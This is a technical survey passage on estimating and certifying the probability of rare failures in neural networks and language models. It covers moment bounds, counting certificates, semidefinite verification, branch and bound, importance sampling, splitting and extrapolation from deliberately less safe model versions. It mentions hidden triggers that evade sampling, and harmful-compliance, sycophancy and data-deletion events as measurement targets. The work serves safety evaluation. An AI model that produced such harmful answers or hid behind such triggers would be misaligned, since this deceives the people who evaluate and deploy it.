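A more careful approach is to bound the error in the moments and find the worst distribution whose moments fall within those bounds. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye developed this idea in a 2010 paper on *distributionally robust optimisation*, the study of decisions that must work for every distribution in a set. Their set contains every distribution whose mean lies in a small ellipsoid around the sample mean and whose covariance, measured around the sample mean, is at most γ times the sample covariance. A semidefinite program can still find the worst case over this set.

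The adjustment raises the bound only slightly if the errors are small. For example, if the standardised margin X has a mean between −0.1 and 0.1 and an average square of at most 1.1, the two-moment bound at t = 5 rises from 3.8% to 4.3%.

To justify such a set, Delage and Ye need a known radius R that the standardised variable never exceeds. LayerNorm provides one for the benchmark's models, but it may be many standard deviations. If R = 50, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence overall allows the true mean to be up to 0.58 above the sample mean, and the average square to be up to 13.3 above its sample value. The bound at t = 5 is then 42%.

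Sharper inequalities reduce the allowances, but they can't exclude inputs that the sample could easily have missed. A value of X = 50 with probability 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ would add only 0.11 to the variance but 286 to the fourth moment. In the running example, the kurtosis must be below about 24 to improve on Cantelli's bound. If the margin can go more than about 26 standard deviations above its mean, 65,536 clean samples can't show that its kurtosis is below that threshold.

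Without a limit on the margin's range, a sample cannot certify even its mean. An input with probability 10⁻⁹ will almost certainly be missing from the sample, yet it could shift the mean by any amount if its margin is extreme enough. Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a general version of this in 1956.

### Counting certificates for language models

Recent certificates for language models mostly use counting. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) fixes one prompt, samples answers and applies a Clopper–Pearson interval to the share that a classifier calls harmful. The interval is two-sided, so half of the permitted error goes to the lower limit. If the classifier flags none of n answers, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 5.3/n, compared with 4.6/n for a one-sided limit.

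In the paper's example, the sample at temperature 0.7 contained no harmful answers and the one at 1.0 contained four. Each harmful answer made the limits jump. The paper's main contribution is a better *lower* bound. The method steers the model towards harmful answers, then adds up the original model's exact probabilities for the harmful answers found. The bound is valid however crude the steering is, but it cannot show that a prompt is safe.

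*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit to the rate at which a guardrail, a model that screens messages, misses attacks. The same data help choose the guardrail's prompt and certify it. If a developer compares 20 prompts on the same clean data and keeps the best, a standard correction divides the permitted error by 20. At 95% confidence, this doubles the limit from 3.0/n to 6.0/n. The limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same distribution as the test attacks.

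Large samples take a lot of compute. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a million random samples for each of 50 harmful prompts to certify a defence, and the full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. A million samples with no failures certify a failure rate of at most 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Certifying 10⁻⁹ would take three billion. Wu and Hilton could draw that many only because their models were so small.

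### When do moments still add something?

The limit on clean samples does not apply to moments calculated without sampling. The benchmark's input tokens are independent and have known probabilities, so a program can calculate the exact mean and covariance of the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, by summing over the vocabulary. A quantity that depends on two input positions may require summing over up to 2.3 billion pairs of tokens, which is feasible, but three positions can have 1.1 × 10¹⁴ combinations. A logit bound needs moments of the final activations, which can depend on all 21 to 34 positions, so calculating them by enumeration is infeasible.

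Moments also help when the individual outputs are gone. For privacy, a company might store running totals of activations and their products instead of users' conversations. If someone later identifies a harmful token, nobody can count how often it came top, but the moment bound still limits the fraction of *logged* queries on which it did. The bound has no sampling error, because the moments are exact for those queries. At a distance of five standard deviations, the token came top on at most one logged query in 26. Extending that result to future queries is again subject to the sampling limit.

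Moment bounds might also help when judging outputs is slow. If an expert needs a day to decide whether one output is catastrophic, 865 clean samples take 865 days of work. A score that is quick to compute and has known moments could replace some of that work, but only if someone can prove that every catastrophe produces a high score, because the bound limits only the probability of a high score.

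### From input moments to an output guarantee

*Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) derives a guarantee about a network's output from the network's weights and the mean and covariance of its *input*. It covers networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs.

1. **Enclose the input.** After whitening, the squared distance between an input with n coordinates and its mean averages n. It exceeds n/ε with probability at most ε, so an ellipsoid with squared radius n/ε contains the input with probability at least 1 − ε. For n = 2 and ε = 5%, the radius is 6.3 standard deviations. If the input is known to be Gaussian, 2.4 is enough.
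2. **Describe each ReLU with quadratic constraints.** The equation y = max(0, x) is equivalent to y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. Any two neurons also satisfy (y₁ − y₂)² ≤ (y₁ − y₂)(x₁ − x₂).
3. **Enclose the output.** A semidefinite program multiplies these constraints by adjustable weights, adds them up and looks for the smallest ellipsoid that must contain the output whenever the input lies in the first ellipsoid.

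If the output ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the network is safe with probability at least 1 − ε.

For a single neuron, the certificate is short enough to check by hand. Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the failure is y = max(0, x) > 5. Expanding both sides confirms that

10(5 − y) = (25 − x²) + (5 − y)² + (x − y)² + 2y(x − y).

The last term is zero because y is either 0 or x, and the two squares are never negative. So if x² ≤ 25, the right-hand side is at least 0, and therefore y ≤ 5. The probability that x² exceeds 25 is at most 1/25, so the failure probability is also at most 1/25. Applying Cantelli's inequality directly to x gives 1/26, which is only slightly tighter.

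The first step gives a much looser bound when there are many inputs. The earlier bound for a convex event at distance d was 1/(1 + d²), but the bound for an ellipsoid of radius d is n/d². For 512 activations and d = 5, the ellipsoid bound is about 20, which is useless because a probability never exceeds 1. A prompt of 30 tokens with 512 numbers each has 15,360 input coordinates. To certify a failure rate of one in 1,000, the ellipsoid would need a radius of about 3,900 standard deviations, even though a typical input is only 124 from the mean. The network would have to be safe throughout that ellipsoid, which contains almost nothing resembling text.

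Deeper networks add more slack. If the layers never get wider and their weight matrices have full rank, Fazlyab and colleagues can repeat the calculation layer by layer, but each new ellipsoid includes points that the network cannot produce. Otherwise, they have to solve one larger optimization problem for the whole network.

The method was tested on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons. Plots compare the 95% ellipsoid with 10,000 sampled outputs but give no numerical measure of tightness.

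In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras (2025) later ran the semidefinite program on 60 toy networks to check whether the output stayed positive with probability at least 95%. Half the networks had five inputs and two layers of ten neurons, and the other half were small convolutional networks. According to a large sampling run, 49 of the networks met the 95% requirement, but the semidefinite program certified none of them. On larger networks, it ran out of memory or exceeded the two-minute limit. The method has an adjustable weight for every pair of neurons in a layer, so ten layers of 1,024 neurons would need about 5.2 million weights.

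### Carrying a penalty through the layers

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, avoid the input ellipsoid by using penalties, much as the polynomial q did for a single margin. Let x₁ to x_K be the activations at successive layers, and let c(x_K) equal 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. For any functions λ₁ to λ_K,

E[c(x_K)] = E[λ₁(x₁)] + Σ E[λₖ₊₁(xₖ₊₁) − λₖ(xₖ)] + E[c(x_K) − λ_K(x_K)],

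where k runs from 1 to K − 1, because all the λ terms cancel. Replacing every average after the first with the largest value that the expression inside it can take gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Each of these maximisations involves only one step through the network, so it is much easier than analysing the whole network at once. An optimiser then adjusts the functions to lower the total.

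If the first layer is linear and λ₁ is linear or quadratic, the first average depends only on the mean and covariance of the input. This is a moment bound that passes through the network. Berrada and colleagues prove that the right functions make the bound exact. The right λₖ gives the probability of failure for each possible set of activations at layer k, so finding it would already solve the problem.

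In practice, they use simple functions and get loose bounds. They tested whether image networks keep low confidence on unfamiliar images after someone slightly alters the pixels. They scored how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For their largest network, VGG-64, with about 500,000 parameters, they guaranteed a score of at least 29.5%, which is better than the 0% earlier methods guaranteed but still worse than chance. An attack reduced the actual score only to 67.4%, so the true worst case is between 29.5% and 67.4%.

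In another experiment, knowing the mean barely improved the guarantee. The pixels had random noise with mean zero, confined to ±0.04. The guarantee was 5.4% from the range alone, 5.6% with the mean as well, and 23.2% when λ₁ included an exponential. The larger improvement probably comes from the assumption that the noise is independent across pixels, which the bound can use when λ₁ includes an exponential. Berrada and colleagues credit a sub-Gaussian condition with scale 0.1, but any noise with mean zero and a range of ±0.04 is already sub-Gaussian with scale 0.04, so this condition adds no information.

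Their introductory example also contains an error. It takes a Gaussian variable X with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, truncates it to the interval from 0 to 1, and gives 0.37 as an upper bound on the average of exp(−X). The calculation still uses 1 as the mean of X, but truncation lowers the mean to 0.54. The true average is 0.61, so the published bound is false; the corrected bound is 0.66. The error does not affect the theorem.

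### Propagating the whole distribution

One could track the whole distribution instead of a few moments. *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions* (Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this with the characteristic function of a random variable X, which is the average of exp(isX) for every real number s. This function determines the distribution and exists even for the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean or variance. The paper gives an exact formula for how a ReLU changes the characteristic function of one neuron.

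The method combines neurons by multiplying their characteristic functions. Wang and Tsiotras point out that this assumes the neurons in each layer are independent. Neurons that share inputs usually are not, and if their outputs tend to rise and fall together, their sum varies more than it would if they were independent, so the method can underestimate the risk.

On 1,000 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the average error in the probability was between 0.02 and 0.10, depending on the numerical settings. For one network, the method gave 23.6% instead of 27.9%. The largest network had five hidden layers of 50 neurons. These results are uncertified estimates, like those of cumulant propagation, which passes moments through the layers. Even an error of 0.02 is far too large for an event with probability 10⁻⁶.

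### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* repeatedly splits a hard problem into easier cases. For a neural network, it divides the input space into regions and tries to prove that each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The failure probability is then at most the total probability of the unsafe and undecided regions. Splitting the undecided regions into smaller ones lowers this bound.

*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) splits the inputs in this way. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to choose splits that put large regions on one side of the safety boundary. The samples only guide the search, and a separate program proves each region safe or unsafe.

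On nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five Gaussian inputs and 300 neurons, Li, Chen and colleagues certified failure rates of at most 1.5% to 8.7%. The gap between their upper and lower bounds was 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, it was between 8 and 65 points. These networks are tiny, yet many of the upper bounds are looser than the 3.8% that Cantelli's inequality gives at t = 5. (The comparison is rough, since some of these networks really do fail on more than 1% of inputs.)

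Splitting the input space becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Wang and Tsiotras instead split on the state of a neuron, with one case where its ReLU passes the value through and one where it outputs zero. Once the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is linear. Before then, a standard technique bounds the output between two linear functions of the input. The probability that a linear function of Gaussian noise is positive is easy to calculate, so each case has an upper and a lower bound. The algorithm always splits the case with the largest gap between its bounds.

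The better method depends on the number of inputs. On collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, Boetius and colleagues' method settled 92% of the problems in two minutes, compared with 48% for Wang and Tsiotras's. On fully connected networks with 3,072 inputs and ten layers of 1,024 neurons (about 12.6 million weights), Wang and Tsiotras's method settled all of the problems, compared with 43% for Boetius and colleagues'. Convolutional networks were harder. The best version of Wang and Tsiotras's method settled a third of the problems for one with only four hidden layers.

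These tests check something easier than whether a catastrophe is rare enough. The largest ones check whether the network avoids one particular wrong label at least 95% of the time when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of less than 0.0002 per pixel is added to one correctly classified image. The method also assumes bounded inputs. In their toy tests, Wang and Tsiotras cut the noise off at a region containing 99.7% of it. The remaining 0.3% is far more than enough to contain a one-in-a-million failure, so a certificate for the original noise would need a larger region.

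The last step also relies on sampling. When several neurons have fixed states, calculating a case's exact probability is slow, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate it from 100,000 draws and report a confidence level. At the 95% threshold, over 99.5% of their certificates had confidence above 99.99%. At a threshold of 99.9999%, their formula gives at most 14% confidence from the same number of draws. About six million draws would restore the confidence, which is feasible because checking each draw only requires testing some linear inequalities.

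### How far is this from a language model?

| Method | Largest network tested | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Fazlyab and colleagues | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Two input numbers |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | About 300 neurons | Five input numbers |
| Berrada and colleagues | 0.5 million parameters | Neurons switched off at random |
| Wang and Tsiotras | 12.6 million weights | Small noise on one image |
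| Wadhwa and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | Output tokens for one prompt |

The largest network verified for random inputs, by Wang and Tsiotras, is smaller than any in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. In the benchmark's models, the matrix that turns 512 activations into 48,262 logits alone has 24.7 million weights. Llama-3.1-8B is more than 600 times larger than Wang and Tsiotras's network.

Size may be a smaller problem than the inputs and architecture of language models. The linear brackets are tight when all the inputs lie close together, as slightly noisy copies of an image do. Changing one word of a prompt replaces that word's embedding with a completely different vector, so the brackets would have to cover a much larger region. Transformers also multiply activations together in their attention layers, which makes the brackets looser than they are for ReLUs alone.

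Unlike the other methods in the table, the one in the last row doesn't analyse the inside of the network. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes one prompt and uses the model's probability for each possible next token. It builds a tree of partial answers, always extending the most probable one, and checks each complete answer for harm. The probability of a harmful answer is at most the total probability of the harmful answers found and the unfinished branches. This bound is certain, given the test for harm, and the paper reports such bounds for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

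The unchecked probability is also hard to make small. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the most likely token always has probability 90%. The most likely complete answer then has probability 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, so checking half of the total probability takes at least about 19,000 answers. Certifying that the probability of a harmful answer is at most 10⁻⁶ requires checking all but a millionth of the total. The main results of Wadhwa and colleagues therefore concern prompts that they can prove *risky*. They found up to 7.6 times as many of these as a sampling method with the same budget.

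To cover a distribution of prompts, they sample prompts and compute a confidence interval, so the limit on clean samples applies again. Building a tree over the prompts as well would avoid sampling but cover almost none of the distribution. In the earlier example of a 30-token input, each prompt has probability 10⁻⁹⁰, so a billion prompts account for only 10⁻⁸¹ of the total probability.

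## How does importance sampling compare?

Certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by counting takes about three billion samples with no failures, because almost all sampled inputs are nowhere near failure. *Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution, the *proposal*, which produces failures often, and then corrects for the change. With a good proposal, a few hundred samples can measure a probability that would take hundreds of millions of ordinary samples. However, the result is only an estimate, and a poor proposal usually makes it too low.

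Let p(x) be the probability of input x under D and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

Pr[failure] = Σ p(x)·f(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·f(x).

The last sum is an average over inputs drawn from the proposal q, so we can estimate it by drawing n inputs from q, adding up the *weights* w(x) = p(x)/q(x) of those that fail, and dividing by n. If q gives nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce, this estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true probability.

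Suppose a model fails on only two inputs, A and B. D draws A with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 10⁻⁷, so the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶. A good proposal might draw A 45% of the time, B 5% of the time and harmless inputs otherwise. Each failure then has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶. About half the samples fail, so the estimate is near 10⁻⁶. With 100 samples, its relative standard error is 10%. Sampling directly from D would take 100 million samples to reach the same error.

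Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If r is the probability of failure under the proposal, the squared relative error is

[(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]/n,

where χ² is the average squared relative deviation of the weights from their mean, among failing samples. The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces failures. The second is large when it makes some failures much more common but not others. In the example r = 1/2 and the weights are equal, so the bracket is 1 + 0 = 1. The ideal proposal is D restricted to the failures. It would give the exact answer from one sample, but building it requires knowing the failure probability already.

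Suppose the margin in the running example is Gaussian with t = 5, and the proposal shifts its mean up to the threshold. About 570 samples then give a relative error of 10%, compared with 350 million from D. The hard part in a real network is finding *inputs* with high margins, because nobody can draw margins directly.

### Why is an unbiased estimate not an upper bound?

Now suppose whoever built the proposal found only B. This proposal draws B half the time and A once in a million draws, so B has a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and A a weight of 0.9. About 99% of runs of 10,000 samples miss A and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁷, which is ten times too low. In the other 1% of runs, the estimate is about 9 × 10⁻⁵, or 90 times too high. The average over all runs is still 10⁻⁶, but a developer normally has only one run.

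A typical run does not reveal the error. Every failing sample has the same weight, so the calculated standard error is 1%, and the *effective sample size*, a common check for uneven weights, indicates no problem. The true variance, however, is almost as large as that of counting. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot show whether the proposal covers unseen failures. If the proposal misses both A and B, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero.

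Unbiasedness gives a lower limit on the true probability. The estimate is never negative and averages to the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it is at least 20 times too high in at most 5% of runs. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a valid lower limit at 95% confidence, however bad the proposal is. Unbiasedness gives no similar upper limit, because an estimator can be far too low in 99% of runs and still average to the true probability if it is high enough in the rest.

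### What would give a valid upper limit?

A proven bound on the weights would be enough. Suppose no failing input has a weight above W. The true probability μ is then at most W·r, so r is at least μ/W, and the chance that n samples are all clean is at most (1 − μ/W)ⁿ. After n clean samples, the upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is

W·(1 − δ^(1/n)) ≈ W·ln(1/δ)/n.

For W = 1, this is the limit from counting. For W = 10⁻⁴, 65,536 clean samples give a limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, ten thousand times lower than the limit from counting with the same number of samples.

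But since r can't exceed 1, μ is at most W, so a proof that W = 10⁻⁴ already certifies a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁴ without any sampling. Such a proof is occasionally plausible. For example, if a model could provably fail only on inputs containing a particular token, and that token appeared in one of every 10,000 inputs from D, one could sample only those inputs and give each a weight of 10⁻⁴. It is hard to see how to prove something like this for a trained network.

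Mixing the proposal with D also bounds the weights, but not usefully. If a tenth of the samples come from D, no weight exceeds 10, and the limit is ten times higher than from counting. Using only the samples from D would give the same limit.

When some samples fail, a proven limit on the variance can replace the limit on the weights. In the Gaussian example, Cantelli's inequality applied to 65,536 samples gives a 95% upper limit only 4% above the estimate. The variance is known only because the example assumes a Gaussian.

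Without such a proof, the limit on clean samples still applies, because its derivation also holds for inputs drawn from a well-chosen proposal distribution.

### Two samplers on the benchmark

Wu and Hilton tested two importance samplers, which differ in how they build the proposal.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* keeps the input tokens independent but changes how likely each one is. The gradient of the target token's logit gives a rough prediction of how much that logit would change if a given token stood at a given position. Averaged over sampled inputs, this prediction is the token's score s, and the new probabilities are

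qᵢ(token) ∝ pᵢ(token)·exp(sᵢ(token)/T).

The temperature T controls how far the proposal moves away from D. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% under D and scores of 0 and 3, the second token's probability rises to 69% at T = 1. The scores depend on which inputs the sampler uses to compute the gradients, so it works in 256 rounds of 256 inputs. The first round samples from D, and each later round uses a running average of the earlier scores. The final estimate is the average over all the rounds.

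This proposal can't represent interactions between tokens. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens are identical, no single token deserves a high score. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* therefore scores whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(target logit of x/T).

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, so Wu and Hilton use a random walk. At each step they pick a position, use the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accept or reject the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit each input in proportion to q(x) in the long run. They run 32 walks at once, discard the first third of the steps and keep 65,536 samples.

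The weights now contain an unknown constant, which is estimated from the same samples. The estimate becomes a weighted fraction, in which each sample counts in proportion to exp(−logit/T), and is no longer exactly unbiased. (The paper's pseudocode gives the reciprocal of the weight, but the formula in its text is correct.) Both methods also raise the target's logit rather than its margin, so they can waste samples on inputs that raise a competitor's logit just as much.

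The table gives the Itakura–Saito loss of each method, with the gradient method first and the random walk second. Lower is better.

| Inputs | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal strings | 2.05 / 1.40 | 2.67 / 1.50 | 2.31 / 2.08 |
| Capitalised pieces of Python names | 1.20 / 2.02 | 1.92 / 2.06 | 2.09 / 2.30 |
| Python tokens ending in a colon | 1.22 / 1.03 | 2.30 / 1.90 | 2.13 / 1.17 |
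| Python tokens starting with "if" | 1.09 / 1.45 | 1.03 / 1.25 | 1.84 / 0.93 |
| Capitals after "He/She screamed" | 1.48 / 2.40 | 1.93 / 1.70 | 2.05 / 1.30 |
| English words | 1.45 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 1.45 | 0.99 / 1.31 |
| Spanish tokens | 1.64 / 2.15 | 1.10 / 2.31 | 1.66 / 2.19 |
| Pattern completion | 0.80 / 1.23 | 1.64 / 1.05 | 2.30 / 0.55 |
| Average | 1.37 / 1.55 | 1.70 / 1.65 | 1.92 / 1.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

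The random walk's average loss on the 4-layer model was about 1.48, the same as an estimator would have if it were always 3.8 times too low. Wu and Hilton also scored squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. By that measure, the walk's estimates on the 4-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess.

The gradient method does better on the smallest model and the random walk on the largest. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less well approximated by linear functions and respond more to combinations of tokens. The results vary a lot between input distributions. On the 4-layer model, the walk was almost perfect on the pattern-completion prompts, but on pieces of Python names neither method did much better than a constant estimate.

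Many of the raw estimates are zero, though the curve-fitting step described earlier hides this. Parulekar and Liu report that for the rarest targets the samplers often find no triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the extreme case of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, so any importance sampler returns zero, even though the probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

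### Splitting a rare event into common ones

*Splitting* approaches a failure in stages instead of all at once. For increasing thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K on the margin, with the last one at the event itself,

P(margin > L_K) = P(margin > L₁) × P(margin > L₂ | margin > L₁) × … × P(margin > L_K | margin > L_K₋₁).

Each factor can be large enough to measure by counting, even though the product is tiny. A typical run goes like this:

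1. Draw 1,000 inputs from D and keep the 100 with the highest margins. The lowest margin among these becomes the first threshold.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
3. Change each copy with a random walk that would sample from D, except that it rejects any move below the threshold.
4. Repeat from the new population until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

If the margin in the running example is Gaussian, the thresholds are about −7.4, −5.3, −3.8, −2.6, −1.5 and −0.5, and 28.7% of the last population has a positive margin. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. With seven populations of 1,000, its relative error would be about 24% if the walks mixed perfectly. Sampling 7,000 inputs directly from D would almost certainly produce no failures.

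Splitting needs a score that rises on the way to a failure. Suppose a hidden trigger makes the margin jump from −10 to +5 when four particular tokens appear together, but any three of them have no effect. Then the inputs that survive each round have high margins for unrelated reasons, and nothing steers the walk towards the trigger. The estimate will usually be zero or reflect only other, more gradual ways to fail.

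In 2019 Stefan Webb and colleagues used splitting with Metropolis–Hastings walks to estimate how often image classifiers violate a safety threshold under random inputs. The method suits images because the walk can change a pixel slightly. It is harder to apply to text, because a token can only be swapped for another token. Parulekar and Liu avoid this difficulty by splitting on a model's activations instead of its text.

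Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, keep text inputs but generate them from a continuous space. They draw a short vector of Gaussian random numbers, map it to points among the token embeddings of a second, "surrogate" language model, and replace each point with the nearest token. A small change to the vector then makes a small change to the prompt. The method uses only the tested model's answers, so it also works on closed models. It produced estimates for ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes from as few as 200 evaluations.

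Eshra and colleagues target very long answers and, for the open-weight models, very repetitive ones. Length and repetition both have natural scores that can rise gradually, but "The agent deleted important data", an example from Yang and colleagues, has no such score. The probability also refers to an artificial prompt distribution, which depends on the choice of surrogate. Eshra and colleagues say that their numbers do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in deployment.

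### Estimating the risk of one prompt

Several newer methods fix the prompt and estimate how often a randomly sampled answer is harmful, which is called the elicitation probability p(x). Importance sampling suits this problem because developers often have, or can make, a less safe version of the same model. They sample answers from that version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one.

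The weight of an answer is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities for each sampled token typically differ by 10% in a random direction, the weights of 50-token answers typically vary by a factor of 2. If the probabilities differ by 50%, the weights vary by a factor of about 18. A less safe model that behaves too differently from the original gives unstable estimates, even if all its answers are harmful.

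Angell and colleagues make the less safe version by shifting the model's internal activations. To keep it close to the original, they blend the two models' token probabilities and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings by searching over a tenth of the queries. The blending keeps every weight finite but does not give a useful bound W. If half of each token's probability comes from the original model, the weight of a 100-token answer could still be as high as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

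On the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. They also tested two of the models for sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. The advantage over brute-force sampling was largest when the behaviour was rare.

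The brute-force references used 10,000 samples per request, which is too few to check estimates much below 10⁻⁴. Even 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. Angell and colleagues also left out requests whose reference was zero. For Olmo-3-7B, that removed about 82% of all requests, including all those where a rare-event method would be most useful.

Some of the published estimates are far below this range. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B, because none of Qwen's sampled answers counted as harmful. One rewording of the question raised the Qwen estimate to 0.14. The Phi-4 figure may be right, but a proposal that missed the main route to a harmful answer could produce the same number.

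Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events by choosing ones with known probabilities. Their main event is that a particular token appears somewhere in the answer. To measure its probability precisely, they sample ordinary answers and add up the model's probability of producing the token next at each step before it first appears. Every answer contributes to the estimate, so the standard error for the rarest events was only 0.74% with GPT-2 Small and 1.32% with the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

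They build the proposal by training the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal concentrates on a few easily found answers and the estimates become far too low, as in the example with inputs A and B. They therefore adjust the penalty during training according to how uneven the observed importance weights are. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, after accounting for training.

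The errors were still large. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 5% of the estimates for an average event with probability below 10⁻⁷ were off by a factor of more than 16. The training signal was also unusually helpful, because it was the target token's own probability. For a real harm, someone would have to find a signal that rises along *every* likely route to it. Yang and colleagues point out that missing some of the routes makes the estimate unreliable, while covering too much only wastes samples.

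Dorman and Gillman use a random walk over answers instead of a second model. Each step cuts the current answer at a random point and generates a new ending, and the walk is biased towards answers with extreme values of a chosen score. They then combine walks with different strengths of bias to recover the original probabilities. They studied 100-token continuations of one story opening, generated by TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the text is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability.

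Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples, the walks reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than those samples did. Many of the least readable texts they found repeat a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, yet the model still assigns them a fairly high probability. But when Dorman and Gillman doubled the length of the walks, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100%. They think these estimates are probably right to within an order of magnitude. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the walks they ran, so the intervals cannot account for a kind of answer that no walk reached. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on token events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none of them.

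### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe version of the model, but they average its logits with the original's in different proportions instead of reweighting its answers. They then measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the original's share increases. If the rate is 10% when the original has a share of 0.7, and 1% at 0.8, extending the line gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴ for the original.

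They tested Qwen 3 4B on requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, keeping only those it refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of these the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. However, their importance sampler drew every answer from the fully unsafe model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to steady the weights.

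This test measures only whether the method ranks the requests correctly. The score would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. The straight line is also just an observed pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may break in other settings. Putting a confidence limit on the result requires assuming that the pattern holds all the way to the original model.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

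A developer who has estimated p(x) for 1,000 prompts may want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. Jones and colleagues forecast this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability to a score,

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x)),

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach them. Suppose the line puts the worst of 100 prompts at 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten, which gives about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

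They forecast three quantities: the highest p(x) among n prompts, the share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold, and the probability of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts gets one answer. The main tests used prompts asking Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts of the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts.

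To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, although a model can reveal the same information in many wordings. Angell and colleagues later used their estimates of p(x) for whole answers. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. The split was random, so rewordings of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

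A forecast like this relies on the prompts that almost elicit harm to show how bad the worst ones will be. Even the ten worst ordinary prompts contain no information about a separate trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts, and they did not test deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

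### Different probabilities

"Probability" means different things in these results, so 10⁻⁷ from one method is not comparable with 10⁻⁷ from another.

| Work | What is random | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | The input | Give one token the top score |
| Eshra and colleagues | The prompt, from an artificial distribution | Answer at great length or repetitively |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer to one prompt | Give an answer that a classifier calls harmful |
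| Yang and colleagues | The answer to one prompt | Produce given tokens or exceed a profanity score |
| Dorman and Gillman | The answer to one prompt | Produce text with an extreme score |
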